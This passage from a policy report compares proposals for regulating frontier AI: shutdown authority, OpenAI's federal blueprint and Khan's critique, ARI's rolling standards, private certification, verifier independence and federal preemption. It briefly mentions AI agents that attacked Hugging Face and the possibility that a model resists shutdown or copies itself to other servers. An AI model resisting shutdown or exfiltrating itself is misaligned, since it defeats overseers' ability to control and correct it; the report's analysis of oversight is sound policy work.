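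Both rules are cautious about ordering a shutdown. Suppose shutting a model down for three days costs its users $300 million, and the feared disaster would cost $50 billion. If the shutdown would certainly prevent the disaster, it is worth the cost whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.6 per cent (0.3 ÷ 50). Yet few judges would regard a 1 per cent chance as strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe. A higher standard of proof can still be sensible, because officials may exaggerate threats and a sudden shutdown can be dangerous if hospitals or power companies depend on the model.

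The power would also have physical limits. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* says the report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. The report proposes that developers arrange shutdown procedures with their cloud providers in advance, and that independent experts test whether a model could resist them or copy itself elsewhere. A shutdown order might therefore have worked against the agents that attacked Hugging Face if officials had known about them in time, but it would do little about a stolen model or one whose weights anyone can download.

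### OpenAI's federal blueprint and its critic

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the laws of California, New York and Illinois and proposes that Congress turn their common requirements into a national law. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before their public release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

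Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, examines OpenAI's plan clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). She argues that a mandatory evaluation without the power to block a release is closer to advice. She accepts that disclosure and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for most harms, but adds that neither can undo a catastrophe. The plan does prevent a single official from controlling what companies may publish, which Khan calls a legitimate value.

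Under the deadline rule, if CAISI can finish three evaluations in the time allowed and five developers submit models at once, two of them can release their models unevaluated. A developer that expects a bad result therefore has an incentive to submit when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead, so that a staff shortage does not lead to automatic approval.

She also points out that several of the plan's central terms have no agreed meaning. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the federal government had still not settled which ones companies must report. OpenAI would also limit reports of critical incidents to those "involving deployed models". Read literally, that would exclude the breach of Hugging Face, which happened the month after the blueprint appeared and mainly involved a model OpenAI had not released.

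Eight days after OpenAI stated its position, Anthropic took a different one. It proposed a testing system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

The table compares the three main plans.

| | ARI | California's report | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the safeguards | A federal regulator | The state, using licensed verifiers' findings | The developer, after advice from CAISI |
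| How the minimum changes | The regulator resets it periodically but cannot lower safety margins | The state sets it; the announcement gives no method for raising it | CAISI develops standards, but no rule links them to a minimum level of safety |
| Who chooses the verifier | The government examines first; later the developer chooses one verifier and the government another | The state licenses verifiers and might assign them | The developer hires its own auditor |
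| Power to stop a model | Yes, but the government must go to court within 72 hours | Yes, unless a court suspends the order | CAISI cannot block a release |

### Private certification and regulatory markets

The policy analyst Dean Ball has proposed letting developers choose to be certified by private bodies that the government would authorise and oversee. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

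A developer would have good reason to seek certification. If it faced a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a $5 billion lawsuit, protection would be worth $50 million a year, far more than certification would probably cost. But once certified, it would have less reason to do more than the certifier required, so the public would depend almost entirely on the certifier's standard. Ball's supporters can answer that lawsuits are a poor deterrent to catastrophe, since a company worth $10 billion loses everything whether it causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion.

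ARI would never let a good inspection protect a developer from a lawsuit, and OpenAI also opposes "blanket safe harbors". The two organisations disagree on many other issues, so legal immunity may be the hardest part of Ball's proposal to pass.

Gillian Hadfield, who proposed regulatory markets with Jack Clark, was one of the four experts who advised on California's report. The report's licensed verifiers resemble the private regulators in her proposal, because the government would set the standards and the verifiers would work out how to test for them. Private regulators competing for developers' business could attract it by being lenient as well as by improving their tests. The government can detect leniency fairly easily where failures are common, for example if self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash more often than those overseen by another. Catastrophes such as pandemics are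 too rare to compare in this way, so for these risks the government would have to test some models itself.

ARI gives private verifiers much less freedom. They would have no power to make or interpret standards, and the government would always do some of the examinations for each risk, partly to see whether its results matched theirs.

### The case for waiting

Technology trade associations opposed SB 813, and fear of premature rules has influenced AI policy since the first licensing proposals. If a legislature chooses the wrong test, developers may spend years improving their scores on it while a different danger grows. Small companies may also find it harder to catch up. Khan argues that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan could impose a cost on any start-up that wants to compete at the frontier.

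Bullock and a co-author argue that a government should gather information now and keep its options open. It can require reports, hire experts and prepare emergency powers before it decides how safe a model must be. In their view, this would keep it from fixing a poor standard in law and leave it ready to act if the evidence points to greater risk.

This order is sensible, and most of ARI's quarterly reporting would fit it. But a government may lose some options while it waits. It cannot recall model weights that thieves have copied, and in a few years it might find that developers had already handed most of their research to AI. It could start with minimum standards for things it can already measure, such as how often a developer tests its models, and leave harder questions for later cycles.

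A rolling standard should in principle worry these critics less than a fixed one, because the regulator expects to correct it. ARI's rule against backsliding makes this less reassuring, because some mistakes become permanent if the standard cannot be loosened.

### Whether a rule against backsliding discourages promises

Suppose the federal limit on successful attacks is 2 per cent and Developer A is considering a public promise to keep them below 1 per cent. Keeping the promise would cost $10 million and attract business worth $15 million. There is a 20 per cent chance that A's next model will be much harder to protect, which would add $100 million to the cost of keeping the promise. A expects to gain $5 million if it can withdraw the promise when that happens. If it can't, the expected extra cost is $20 million, so A expects to lose $15 million and will promise only 2 per cent.

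ARI's wording can be read in two ways. It forbids developers to "backslide on safety commitments", which could mean that every promise becomes permanent. But it presents the minimum set in each cycle as what prevents backsliding, so a developer may be free to drop any promise that goes beyond that minimum. The second reading would discourage ambitious promises much less, although A's promise could still help persuade the regulator to make 1 per cent compulsory for everyone, including A.

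The regulator could reduce this problem by relying more on inspection results than on promises. A developer can easily leave a promise out of its framework, but it can't hide a good filter from inspectors who test it, although it could still decide not to build the filter. The regulator could also let developers try a new safeguard for a year before counting the results.

The regulator would also need a way to compare safety margins. Suppose it replaces an old set of attacks with a harder one, and a filter that let through 2 per cent of the old attacks lets through 6 per cent of the new ones. A limit of 6 per cent on the new test would then be roughly as strict as 2 per cent on the old one, although it looks three times as loose. ARI allows technical standards to change in this way as long as the public is no less safe. To convert the limits, the regulator would have to run both tests on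 the same models, and developers would probably dispute the results.

The US Clean Water Act is a useful precedent. A factory's renewed discharge permit generally cannot be looser than its old one, with exceptions for such things as technical mistakes and new information. An AI law could have similar exceptions, provided the developer had to prove that one applied. Showing that a competitor has weaker safeguards should not be enough, because that would bring back the escape clause in Anthropic's old policy.

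### Who pays and assigns verifiers

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, according to CalMatters. California's report recommends that the state license verifiers and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical competence. It also recommends that the state consider directly assigning work to verifiers.

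ARI would introduce verifiers in three phases. At first, the government would do every examination. Later, if it certified that enough competent verifiers existed for a particular risk, the developer would choose one to work alongside the government's examiners. In the last phase, the developer would choose one verifier for each risk and the government would assign another. A large difference between the two verifiers' findings would trigger a review, which would discourage either from ignoring a problem that the other might report.

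ARI would route developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotate verifiers, and cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from one developer, adjusting the cap to the size of the market. That adjustment would matter because Khan counts about five frontier developers. Even if all five paid equal fees to the same verifier, each would provide 20 per cent of the verifier's income from this work, so the verifier could not meet a 15 per cent cap without other clients.

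Khan thinks that such a small market weakens the case for having private verifiers at all. Government assessors could start sooner, would not depend on developers' fees and could work more easily with classified information. ARI agrees that the government should do the work at first but expects the volume to become too great. Five developers with five risks each would need 25 examinations per round, or 50 with two verifiers for each risk. If each developer released four models a year and every model needed a new round, the higher figure would rise to 200 a year. The government could avoid many of these examinations by examining only models that differ substantially from earlier ones.

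Publishing evaluators' findings could provide another check. Anthropic's June proposal, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, would have evaluators publish reviews of developers' risk reports, including whether they thought the redactions were appropriate. A lenient evaluator would then risk its reputation if a later incident or another reviewer proved it wrong.

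California's report also suggests a surcharge on verifiers' fees to pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This would raise money from the firms that benefit most from the technology, but it would also add slightly more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a superficial one. A flat charge on each developer would avoid this.

### How a federal law would treat stricter state rules

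OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Under ARI's plan, meeting a federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. Suppose federal law allowed developers' safeguards to let through 5 per cent of attacks and California allowed only 2 per cent. OpenAI's proposal would remove California's limit. Under ARI's plan, developers would still have to meet it, but meeting the federal limit would be enough to satisfy a state limit of 10 per cent.

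The argument for a single national rule is strongest where state requirements conflict or duplicate each other. A developer shouldn't have to run three slightly different pathogen tests to prove the same thing in three states. The argument is weaker where one state is stricter than the others, because a developer can usually comply everywhere by meeting the strictest limit. But one state could then set the limit for the whole country, although voters elsewhere had no say.

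ARI's test would be harder to apply to rules that differ in more than one way. For instance, a federal limit of 2 per cent on familiar attacks might protect people less than a state limit of 5 per cent on new ones. Until a court decided which was more protective, cautious developers would probably follow both.

Timing matters more for OpenAI's version. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws immediately, while CAISI might need years to develop tests and standards. In the meantime, developers would have fewer duties than they have now. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement was ready. It could also let states set stricter limits, so that the federal regulator could learn whether they were practical before imposing them nationally.

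Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's plan or treat it as a minimum that states may exceed, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wiblin, who is campaigning for the plan, thinks Congress is unlikely to override state AI laws before its current session ends and sees a court challenge as the bigger threat. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has since won a seat in Congress, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

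California's legislators can introduce bills to carry out the report's recommendations when they return on 7 December 2026. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". His pledge did not include a method for setting and raising minimum standards, which is harder to write into a bill than either of those measures.
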